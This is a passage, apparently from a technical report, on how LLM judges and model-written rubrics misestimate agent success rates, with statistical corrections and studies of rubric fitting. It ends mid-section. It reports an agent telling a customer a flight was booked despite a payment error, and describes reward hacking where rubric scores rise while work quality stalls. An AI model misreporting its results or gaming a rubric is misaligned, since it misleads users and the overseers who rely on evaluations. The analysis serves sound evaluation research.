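| 50% | 34.5% | 60.5% |
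| 90% | 61.3% | 72.9% |

WebVoyager's judge overstates the success rate of a weak agent and understates that of a strong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this is true of every judge that makes both kinds of error. If an agent's true success rate is p, and the judge passes a fraction a of failures and rejects a fraction b of successes, the errors cancel when pb = (1 − p)a, which happens at p = a / (a + b). The judge overstates success rates below that point and understates those above it. The point is 65% for WebVoyager's judge and 3% for the Universal Verifier, so the Universal Verifier understates the success rate of almost any useful agent.

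Both judges also understate the differences between agents. When the true rate rises by 10 points, the measured rate rises by 10 × (1 − a − b) points, which is 6.7 for the Universal Verifier and 3.1 for WebVoyager's judge. The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success.

### Correcting the rate

If a and b are known, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

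p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the Universal Verifier's 34.5%, the formula gives (0.345 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 0.50, which is the true rate. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

In practice, a and b have to be estimated from runs that both people and the judge have graded. The sample must contain enough failures to estimate a and enough successes to estimate b. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its runs, 200 random runs include only about 20 successes. An estimate of 32% for b would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

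Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The interval is that narrow partly because the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. An agent that succeeds about half the time needs more labels for the same precision. The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for such an agent, assuming 200 randomly chosen labeled runs and enough unlabeled runs to make their sampling error negligible.

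| Method | Universal Verifier | WebVoyager's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count the human labels and ignore the judge | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.0 points | ±21 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±6.6 points |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the Universal Verifier's verdicts add nothing to what the 200 labels already show, and WebVoyager's judge makes the estimate far worse. PPI++, a newer method, makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human success rate in the labeled sample, h, and adjusts it:

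estimate = h + λ(q − s)

Here s is the judge's pass rate on the labeled runs, q is its pass rate on the unlabeled ones, and λ is a weight chosen to minimize the error. If q is higher than s, the agent probably did somewhat better on the unlabeled runs, so the estimate goes up. This adjustment helps about as much as doubling the number of labels when the judge is the Universal Verifier, but it hardly helps with WebVoyager's judge.

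Lee and colleagues also suggest starting with a pilot of about ten successes and ten failures, then putting more of the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. For a judge like the Universal Verifier, which rarely passes failures but often fails successes, that means labeling more successful runs.

These corrections don't work if the labeled runs are unlike the ones being corrected. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for a different share of successes, provided that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the run succeeded. But harder tasks can produce failures that are harder to spot. WebVoyager's judge wrongly passed 60% of failures on the 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web, compared with 45% on the 140 runs, although the agent was Fara-7B in both cases.

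Here is what would happen if someone used the error rates from the 140 runs to correct the pass rates on the 106:

| Judge | Pass rate on the 106 runs | After correction | Success rate according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 64% | 63% | 16% |

The correction moves the Universal Verifier's figure away from the human figure and leaves the other judge's figure almost four times too high. Different annotators labeled the two sets, so part of the change in error rates may come from differences in their standards. But a company that borrows error rates from a published paper has the same problem.

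### Why comparing agents is harder

A judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates for every agent will rank the agents correctly, given enough runs. If its error rates differ between agents, it may rank them incorrectly. Suppose agent A succeeds on 50% of its runs and agent B on 45%. The judge wrongly fails 20% of each agent's successful runs. It wrongly passes 5% of A's failed runs but 15% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing closing messages. The judge would then pass 42.5% of A's runs and 44.25% of B's, ranking B above A.

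| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 42.5% | 44.3% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 52.3% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 50% | 45% |

The judge puts B ahead of A by almost two points. Correcting both agents' scores with error rates measured only on A widens this gap, because the formula divides the whole gap by J, including the part caused by the judge's bias.

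*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than chance. The other judge's values were 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. When the same correction was applied to both models, the estimated difference in accuracy was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. On math questions the J values were closer, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts still put the wrong model ahead by 4.6 points, when the two were practically tied.

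These were single answers, and an agent's long trace could make the problem better or worse. But error rates probably vary between agents too, because the *iOSWorld* judge agreed with people less on some agents' runs than on others', and the failures of strong coding agents are harder to spot.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing one is safe, because a small sample gives a wide interval. Someone comparing ten agents therefore needs labeled runs from all ten, at least at first, which removes much of the saving from a shared correction.

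### Three web benchmarks rescored

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to regrade runs by Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent on three public benchmarks, then compared the results with those of each benchmark's own verifier. WebVoyager and WebTailBench contributed almost 600 runs per agent, and Online-Mind2Web almost 300.

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own verifier | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
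|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

WebVoyager's judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs on WebVoyager, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of the same runs. The judge passed 60% of the runs that the Universal Verifier failed, and failed only 1% of the runs that the Universal Verifier passed.

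This shows that the verifiers disagree, but not which one is right. Rosset and colleagues treat their own verifier, the Universal Verifier, as the reference, and their human labels don't cover WebVoyager. For Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, they have 106 labeled runs, so the success rate can be corrected using error rates from the same agent and benchmark. The Universal Verifier's 15.8% becomes about 19% with the labels annotators gave after seeing its reasoning, and about 32% with the labels they gave before seeing it. The benchmark's own verifier also reported 32%. Both corrected rates are rough, because the samples contain only 17 and 29 successful runs, but the choice of human labels matters as much here as the choice of verifier.

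Two verifiers can approve the same share of runs and still disagree about many of them. On WebTailBench, the benchmark's verifier passed 39.6% of Fara-7B's runs, and the Universal Verifier judged the process good in the same share. Yet the two verdicts differed on 24% of the runs.

GPT-5 scores higher than Fara-7B in every column, so the ranking is the same whichever verifier is used. This is an easy test because the two agents are far apart. But the size of GPT-5's lead varies. On WebVoyager, switching from the benchmark's own judge to the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts increases the lead from 16 points to 33. On WebTailBench, the same switch reduces it from 23 points to 17.

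### Why an average score is not a success rate

The figures so far count runs that a judge passed. Many benchmarks instead report the average rubric score, which is easy to mistake for a success rate because both are percentages. Suppose every task has ten equally weighted criteria, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all ten criteria in only about 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰).

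If the misses aren't independent, agents with the same average score can have very different success rates. An agent that misses one of ten criteria in every run averages 90% and never completes a task. Another that meets every criterion in 90% of its runs and none in the rest also averages 90%, but it completes nine tasks in ten. Converting the average into a success rate therefore requires information about how the misses cluster.

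The reported success rate also depends on the cut-off for passing. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 60% of the rubric's points. By that rule, the agent with ten independent criteria would pass 99.8% of its runs, so the same work could be reported as 35%, 90% or 99.8%.

*MyPCBench* reports both the average rubric score and the perfect rate, the share of runs that met every criterion. Its 184 tasks are requests to a personal assistant working on one fictional user's computer, such as checking whether the user can afford two upcoming trips. A coding agent wrote the rubrics and the researchers audited them. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average score of the runs that missed at least one criterion.

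| Agent | Average rubric score | Perfect rate | Average score of imperfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% | 4% |

Both measures rank the six agents in the same order, but the gaps between agents differ greatly. GPT-5.4 mini's average score is only 6 points above that of Qwen 3.5 35B, yet it completed two and a half times as many tasks perfectly. Qwen's imperfect runs earned slightly more partial credit than GPT-5.5's. This may have to do with how the agents fail, since the two GPT agents accounted for 235 of the 354 cases in which an agent failed a criterion because it declared the task finished too soon.

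The rubrics have 6.5 criteria on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 missed criteria independently, its average score of 81.8% would mean that it met every criterion in very roughly 27% of its runs, half the rate it achieved. Its misses therefore cluster in certain runs, probably because some tasks are much harder than others.

The perfect rate isn't an independent measure of success either, since it comes from the same judge and rubric. It also depends on how many criteria the rubric has. An agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time would complete 73% of tasks with three criteria and 25% of tasks with 13, the fewest and most criteria for any task in *MyPCBench*. Splitting one requirement into three can lower an agent's perfect rate even if its work doesn't change.

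The judge's leniency also affects the average score. On *iOSWorld*, Jang and colleagues report averages from 29% to 81% when the judge read the whole trace, and from 73% to 87% with the more lenient step-by-step judge. The two ranges may not cover exactly the same agents, but lenient grading can be expected to narrow the range of average scores, as it does for pass rates.

### Do the rankings match an independent measure?

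*MyPCBench* can't show whether it ranks agents correctly, because it has no outside check on success. *APeB* checks success against what shoppers actually bought. An agent reads a shopper's search query and past activity, then picks five products from those the shopper looked at. The agent succeeds if the purchased product is among the five or, by a stricter measure, if the agent ranked it first. With about 14 products to choose from, random picks would succeed about 35% of the time by the first measure and about 7% by the second.

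Three judges also scored the agent's intermediate work, including its reading of the query and its summary of the shopper's preferences. Agents with more successes in the top five generally had higher scores. Here are the three for which the paper gives exact averages, all working from vague early queries such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day):

| Agent | Average rubric score | Purchase in the top five | Purchase ranked first |
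|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 75.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.3 | 71.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.1 | 71.1% | 23.6% |

The rubric gives the same order as the top-five measure, but ranking the models by how often they put the purchased product first places GPT-4.1 mini ahead of Qwen3. These two models differ by less than a point on both measures of success, so their true order is unclear. According to the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at inferring preferences and recommending products. It was also third of eight by the top-five measure, but it ranked the purchased product first less often than any of the others.

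*APeB* also tests the rubric under favorable conditions. The judges graded each agent against a statement of the shopper's goal, which GPT-4.1 had written after seeing the whole shopping session, including the purchase. The judges therefore had information about the correct answer that they wouldn't have when grading new requests. The grading dimensions were also fixed, so the result is weak evidence about criteria written separately for each task.

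The biology benchmarks by Diks and colleagues, with their expert-written criteria, have a stricter check because the final answer must match exactly. In SpatialBench-Long, each of these agents made 72 runs with the same software around the model:

| Agent | Runs with the right answer | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | About 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | About 63% |
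| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | About 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | About 56% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rubric score of the six agents, although it tied for the most correct answers. It got eight right and GPT-5.4 got four, yet Gemini's rubric score was about 16 points lower. With so few successes, that difference in correct answers could be luck, so the table doesn't prove that Gemini is better than GPT-5.4, but it doesn't support ranking Gemini last either.

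The choice of judges may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got the highest scores, and the four judges were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which were also among the agents. All four judges ranked the agents in much the same order, but judges from two companies can share a preference for a certain way of working. The difference may also be real. Diks and colleagues read a sample of the traces and found that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents tended to do most of the analysis before choosing the wrong final answer, while Gemini's failures more often came from comparing the wrong groups or handling the data badly. Grading the same runs with a Gemini judge would help to separate the two explanations.

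The mismatch in scBench-Long is much weaker. Diks and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two different agent programs, Claude Code and a simpler one called PI. It succeeded in 16 of 63 runs with Claude Code and 13 with PI, but the PI runs had a slightly higher average rubric score. Chance could easily produce a difference of three runs.

### Do the scores forecast success on new tasks?

Almost nothing is known about how well scores from model-written rubrics on one set of tasks predict an agent's success on different tasks or in real use. No published study seems to have tested this. A company that picks an agent because of its rubric scores is usually assuming that the scores predict such success.

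The closest work is *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, in which Johnson and Helm (2026) aimed to estimate an agent's success rate on a whole benchmark from a handful of runs. For each task, a model writes a rubric with six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code and how it checked its fix. In one task, where Django wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break, the rubric covers whether the agent tried such a username before changing the code. A model then summarizes the trace of each run under these headings, without scoring it. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and predicts the new agent's success rate from the success rates of other agents with similar summaries.

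Johnson and Helm tested this on 107 systems from SWE-bench Verified and 65 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When predicting a system's result, they left out all systems built on the same family of models. The table shows the average error in percentage points when the tasks are chosen at random. The method in the second row uses only passes and failures, together with each task's difficulty as estimated from other systems' results.

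| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench, 1 task | SWE-bench, 20 tasks | Terminal-Bench, 1 task | Terminal-Bench, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of the other systems | 13.9 | 13.9 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Passes and failures | 12.7 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| Summaries under fixed headings | 7.9 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Summaries under task-specific headings | 8.1 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Passes and failures plus task-specific summaries | 8.1 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

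A single trace evidently contains some information about how an agent will do on other tasks in the same benchmark. On SWE-bench, with one run per system, combining summaries with test results identified the better of two systems 88% of the time when their true success rates differed by at least five points, compared with 79% for test results alone. But after 20 tasks, passes and failures predicted the success rate better than the summaries did, and on Terminal-Bench they were best for comparing two systems at every number of tasks tested. Writing separate headings for each task made no difference on SWE-bench with one run, although it helped on Terminal-Bench.

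This is only indirect evidence about rubric scores, because the method never calculates one. It also needs results from dozens of other systems on the same benchmark, which a company testing an agent on its own tasks won't have. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) trains a predictor on three coding benchmarks and tests it on a fourth, but the predictor uses features of the tasks and the agents, not graded traces. Neither study tests agents in real use.

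## Does fitting the criteria to known outcomes make the scores more predictive?

Fitting the criteria to known outcomes can make the scores more predictive, but the gain may be small and can disappear when the agent or its tasks change. In the clearest success, a revised rubric raised a judge's chance-corrected agreement with test results from 0.36 to 0.60 on new coding tasks. In an experiment on customer-service tasks, a revised rubric still barely separated successful runs from failed ones.

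Suppose a company has 100 runs of its booking agent and has phoned the restaurants to find out which bookings exist. A judge grades the runs with the current rubric, and a language model reads the ones that the judge got wrong. If many false passes ended on a page promising to confirm by e-mail, the model might rewrite the confirmation criterion so that such a page doesn't count. The company then freezes the rubric and uses it on runs whose outcomes it doesn't know. This avoids the circularity described earlier, because the outcomes used to revise the rubric come from other runs. But the company can only find out whether the revision helped by testing the new rubric on runs with known outcomes that weren't used for the revision.

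### RubricForge

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried this on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. A run succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state. Their method, RubricForge, starts from a generic rubric for judging agents and improves it in a loop:

1. The judge grades four training runs with one of the rubrics found so far.
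2. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. It has to describe evidence that is visible in a trace, such as an error message from a tool.
3. The judge grades 26 validation runs with the new rubric. If the rubric does well enough, it joins the pool.
4. After about 200 gradings, the method freezes the rubric with the most correct verdicts on the validation runs.

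The final rubric has five criteria. The agent must authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfill the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors, and communicate clearly. This one list serves every task in the benchmark, so it can't mention a particular flight or refund. Quinn and colleagues tested it on 62 new runs, 10 of which had succeeded:

| | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
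|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Failed runs passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.485 |

With RubricForge, the judge passed six failed runs instead of nine, a drop of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The judge's verdicts with the two rubrics differed on three runs, and the RubricForge verdict was correct each time. If the rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same one a quarter of the time, so this could easily be luck. Quinn and colleagues say that the difference in accuracy isn't significant, and argue that their test was sensitive enough to find a real difference because it found one between RubricForge and two other judges. But with only three disagreements, no result could have been significant at the usual 5% level, which takes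 at least six, all in the same direction.

Even if the improvement is real, the rubric is a poor predictor of success. Its AUC of 0.485 is no better than chance, and only two of the eight runs the judge passed had succeeded. Marking every run as a failure would have been correct 83.9% of the time.

The way the method chooses a rubric may partly explain the poor result. It picks the rubric with the highest accuracy on runs that mostly failed, so a rubric can be chosen because it makes the judge stricter. The chosen rubric led to correct verdicts on 20 of the 26 validation runs, but marking every run as a failure would have been correct on 22. Balanced accuracy would have been a better measure for choosing the rubric.

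Twenty-six runs are also very few for choosing among several rubrics. The generic rubric was right on 17 runs, or 65%, and the best one was right on 77%. If six rubrics were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes, we would expect the best of them to score about 77% on 26 runs by luck alone. The real rubrics' mistakes must have overlapped, which reduces the gain expected from luck, but the gain still shrank from 11.5 points on the validation runs to 4.8 on the test runs.

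In one of the three runs that only the revised rubric caught, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The revised rubric correctly failed this run, but the first criterion the paper credits is about authentication, which has little to do with a payment error. Removing that criterion, or the ones about verifying the order and communicating clearly, changed none of the reported test results. So even when a rubric is readable, the stated reason for a verdict may not be what produced it.

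The results were no better on WebShop, a simulated online store. The judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the revised rubric and 23 with the generic one.

A weak judge could explain much of this. Quinn and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as both agent and judge, and it may not have been able to apply better criteria. The judge did even worse when they added four labeled runs to the generic rubric as examples, passing 17 of the 52 failures.

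### A stronger judge with better evidence

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, used a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade an agent's changes to the company's code. The rubric had five weighted checks, and the judge could compare each change with the one Meta had adopted. Another Claude model reviewed the judge's mistakes on 127 labeled changes and revised the judge's instructions for up to five rounds. Every new reason to fail a change had to come with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge wouldn't drift toward rejecting everything.

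On 85 new tasks, 13 of which the agent had failed, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's π, a measure close to Cohen's kappa. The judge caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and passed 95% of the good changes, up from 89%. Moving the old rubric's cut-off wouldn't have achieved this, because even the best cut-off, chosen using the test tasks, gave a π of only 0.42. Thirteen failures is a small number, but the gain over the old rubric with a tuned cut-off was significant in each of three repeated gradings.

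Much of this success depended on showing the judge the adopted change, which is a kind of answer key. When the judge saw only the task description and the agent's change, fitting raised π from −0.08 to 0.35, and the judge caught 5 of 13 failures. These figures are probably a little too high because they come from the tasks used to choose the final instructions.

The description and the change probably didn't contain the evidence needed to spot the other failures. Shahidi and colleagues told a model the outcomes and asked it to explain the 13 failures from that material. It couldn't explain 12 of them, because the code looked correct and only the hidden tests showed otherwise. Two teams of engineers who didn't know the outcomes reviewed 25 failures that the model couldn't explain. One team recognized only two as incorrect, and the other only three.

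No wording of the criteria can separate a failure from a success if the two look the same in the evidence the judge sees. A company can check for this before revising the rubric by giving a model the outcomes and asking it to explain each failure using only that evidence. If the model often can't, giving the judge access to the reservation system or the test results will help more than a better rubric.

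### Training the model that writes the rubric

A single revised rubric can't include details specific to one task, such as the terrace at Luca's. One alternative is to train the rubric writer on known outcomes so that it writes better criteria for each new task. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* with a method called SERA, for agents that split up their work. A parent agent gives part of the task to a child agent, which is another copy of the same model. Before the child starts, the parent writes weighted criteria for the subtask, which then stay fixed. Afterwards, the same model scores the child's run in a separate call. A run that didn't complete the subtask gets zero, and any other run gets the weighted share of the criteria it met.

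To train the rubric writing, the researchers copy the environment at the moment of delegation and collect eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or an outside judge decides which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a successful and a failed attempt, they calculate a ranking loss:

loss = max(0, margin − score of the success + score of the failure)

The loss is zero if the success scores higher by at least the margin. Otherwise it is the amount by which the lead falls short. On the frozen rubric for Luca's, the successful OpenTable run scored 0.9 and the failed indoor booking scored 0.8. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is

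max(0, 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.1

The rubric ranks the runs correctly, but their scores differ by less than the required 0.2. If the rubric writer drops the one-point criterion about the restaurant's own page and adds that point to the terrace criterion, the scores become 1.0 and 0.7. The loss is then max(0, 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.7), which is zero. Training averages the loss over all such pairs and makes the model more likely to write rubrics with a low loss. If all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, the method skips them because there are no successes to rank above failures. The loss only compares attempts at the same subtask, so it doesn't teach the model to make scores comparable across tasks.

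Lyu and colleagues trained agents in two text games. In TextCraft-Synth the agent crafts items from recipes, and in TextWorld-Sync several agents cook in a shared kitchen. The table shows how often the trained agents completed the whole task, as checked by a program, depending on what rewarded the child agents during training:

| Reward for the child agents | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
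| A pass or fail from a program or an outside judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Score on the agent's own rubrics, untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Score on the agent's own rubrics, trained on outcomes | 74.8% | 60.3% |

Compared with a simple pass or fail, untrained rubrics helped a little in one game and not at all in the other. Training the rubric writer then added 9.2 points in the cooking game and 2.6 points in the non-cooking game. The larger gain came from training the writer to match an outside judge's verdicts, which stood in for known outcomes because no program could check the cooking game's subtasks.

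The researchers also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread the scores out, which doesn't require known outcomes. In the crafting game, this lowered the agents' success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%, well below the result with untrained rubrics. A wide spread isn't evidence of a good rubric, because a rubric that scores a success 0.9 and a failure 0.1 has the same spread as one that reverses those scores and ranks the failure higher.

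Using a stronger model made little difference in that game. The success rate was 71.4% when Kimi, a much larger model, wrote the rubrics and the agent's own model scored the runs, and 73.1% when Kimi did both. With the agent's own untrained rubrics, it was 72.3%. The trained rubrics did best, but their lead of 1.7 points over Kimi doing both is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. A single self-written rubric for all subtasks gave 67.8%, so criteria specific to the subtask seem to matter.

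These figures are indirect evidence, because they measure how well agents perform after training on the scores, not how well the scores predict success. A more direct test is to let the agent make two attempts at each subtask and keep the one with the higher rubric score. In the cooking game, this raised the fully trained agent's success rate from 65.1% to 67.5%, but the rate without selection varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so the gain is uncertain. An untrained model gained nothing. Both games are synthetic, and the agent had only 4 billion parameters, so we don't know whether training would help a current model write better criteria for bookings or bug fixes.

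### Critics trained on real-world outcomes

Developers can also keep the criteria fixed and train a model to predict success from the trace. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Models proposed features that distinguish good work from bad, and experts edited them into a list of 24, including skipping tests, misunderstanding the request, and a user asking to undo the work. The model o3 then marked these features in about 152,000 pieces of real work, each covering one user request and what the agent did in response.

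The main outcome was code survival, the share of the agent's code that remained in the version the project finally accepted. It was known for only 4% of the requests. The researchers trained a small model, called a critic, to predict both the features and the outcome, so it could also learn from the other 96%.

On held-out requests, the critic trained with the features predicted code survival with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for one trained without them. This is weak evidence that the features help. With two other training targets based on code survival, the critics with features reached only 0.51 and 0.54. For predicting whether the project accepted the change, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

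The critic did much better at choosing among attempts at SWE-bench problems, but probably mostly because it could tell which model had made each attempt. On 148 problems with both passing and failing attempts, it picked a passing one 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the critic without features and 57.9% for a random choice. Each problem had four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among attempts by only one of these models, its lead over a random choice fell from 15.9 points to 3.9 for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

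The features don't predict much without the training either. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, had a judge apply the OpenHands features as a fixed rubric to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem. The chosen attempts solved 58.4% of the problems for one agent and 62.0% for another, while random choices would have solved 58.6% and 64.5%.

Critics trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real work, slightly worse than chance, because the same features relate differently to success in the two settings. On SWE-bench, attempts with an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 points less often than the others, and attempts that kept repeating a failed action succeeded 20 points less often. In real use, an incomplete implementation made almost no difference, and attempts that kept repeating a failed action succeeded 6 points more often.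 A user may guide a stuck agent to a good result, or keep unfinished code and complete it. The success rate was 13 points lower when the user asked to undo the work, but that request only comes after the user has seen the result.

The choice of outcome therefore determines what a fitted score predicts. Whether code survives is an imperfect sign of task success, because buggy code can survive if nobody notices the bug, and a user can delete correct code after a change of plan. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) fitted a judge's instructions to another target, people's scores for 11 qualities of finished software, including its code and ease of use. That brings the judge closer to people's opinion of quality, which is useful but isn't the same as predicting whether the user's task succeeded.

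### How many labeled runs does it take?

About a hundred labeled runs may be enough to revise one rubric if the judge is strong and can see the relevant evidence. Shahidi and colleagues used 127 runs to revise their rubric and another 85 to choose among the versions. RubricForge used 85 for revisions and 26 to choose, with much smaller gains.

The number of runs with the rarer outcome matters more than the total. RubricForge's 111 labeled runs included only 16 successes, which is very few to learn from. Shahidi and colleagues left out some of the good changes so that failures made up about 30% of the training set.

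Testing whether revised criteria predict outcomes better can take more labeled runs than revising them. RubricForge corrected three verdicts on 52 failed runs. A statistically significant result would need six corrections, even if no verdict changed for the worse. At RubricForge's rate, that would take about 104 failed runs, or roughly 124 runs in all. The test runs also can't be used in the revision. The automated redesign of the Universal Verifier showed how easily a lucky result can look like an improvement after repeated trials on the same labels.

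Training a model takes far more data than revising a rubric. With trained rubrics, the agents in the SERA table needed about 367,000 checks by a program in the crafting game and 44,000 verdicts from the outside judge in the cooking game. Collecting that much data is practical in a simulator but not with real bookings.

Companies can collect labels from their ordinary work with little extra effort, but these labels are noisy. In a second experiment, Shahidi and colleagues labeled each change by whether Meta had adopted or abandoned it. Some changes had been abandoned because they were duplicates or because a cleanup program had closed them. A model that knew the outcome therefore reviewed each label first and set it aside if the change itself didn't explain the outcome. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, this filter reduced the share of wrong labels only to 20%. It also kept most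 of the bad changes labeled "good", so the judge could still learn to accept them.

### Do fitted criteria carry over to new tasks?

Fitted criteria can carry over to new tasks of the same kind, as the first Meta experiment shows, but they can stop working when the agent changes. In the second experiment, the old judge had been tuned on changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, and Shahidi and colleagues refitted it on 125 newer changes. On 17 current changes that they hadn't used for fitting, correct verdicts rose from 10 to 13. On 16 changes from the older workflow, correct verdicts fell from 12 to 8, and π dropped from 0.50 to about zero. The samples are tiny, but the results are what one would expect if each judge had picked up patterns specific to one version of the agent.

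A held-out test can miss this problem if it isn't strict enough. Yao and colleagues had a model write criteria for each SWE-bench task by comparing successful and failed attempts at it. Software then searched for the criterion weights that ranked the most pairs correctly. On 3,410 held-out pairs, the fitted weights ranked the better attempt higher 72.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the model's own weights.

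But the held-out pairs came from the same attempts as the pairs used for fitting. If attempt A succeeded and attempts B and C failed, the software could fit the weights on A and B, then be tested on A and C with weights already fitted to give A a high score. On new attempts at the same problems, the rubrics ranked only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs correctly. Some of this drop may have occurred because the agent making the new attempts was changing as it trained on these scores. Even so, 60.9% is the better estimate of how well the rubrics work in practice.

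Criteria fitted to one problem don't help with another, so Yao and colleagues also tested a method for problems without known outcomes. A model writes short lessons about which evidence to trust, based on other problems where the judge ranked the attempts badly. The rubric writer then receives the new problem and the most relevant lessons. The method solved 67.6% of the problems with one agent and 71.4% with another, compared with 63.4% and 69.4% for choosing among finished attempts with task-specific rubrics and no lessons. However, the method also abandons weak attempts early and continues promising ones, so the lessons may explain only part of the improvement. More than half of the lessons used came from the same software project as the new problem, so this was an easy test of whether lessons carry over to new problems.

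Lessons from one agent's attempts don't always suit another agent. On a sample of 100 problems, the weaker agent, Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved one or two more with lessons from the stronger agent, Qwen 3.6 27B, than with its own, a difference too small to mean much. Qwen solved five to seven fewer with lessons from Nemotron's attempts, which suggests that criteria learned from an old agent's mistakes may not help after a company switches to a better agent.

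Moving to a different kind of device is even harder. In their study of phone agents, Wang and colleagues also tested a judge fine-tuned on web runs. It was less accurate on the phone runs than every other judge they evaluated, including those with no special training. That judge was a trained model, whereas a fitted rubric is text that people can read and correct. But a rubric fitted to web bookings could fail in the same way, for example by requiring a confirmation page when the phone app only sends a notification.

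## Do rubric scores still track success when agents are trained on them?

Rubric scores often stop tracking success when models are trained on them. The score can keep rising while the quality of the model's work stays the same or gets worse. The clearest evidence comes from single responses, such as answers to medical questions. Agents trained on model-written criteria have become more successful in several studies, but this doesn't show that the score can still distinguish their successes from their failures.

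### How training changes what a score means

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Take the earlier example of 100 bookings at Luca's, graded with a rubric that leaves out the terrace. The agent gets 40 bookings right, gets full marks for 15 indoor bookings, and loses points for other mistakes in the remaining 45. Training on the score teaches it to avoid those other mistakes but does nothing to discourage indoor bookings. Here are two ways this could end:

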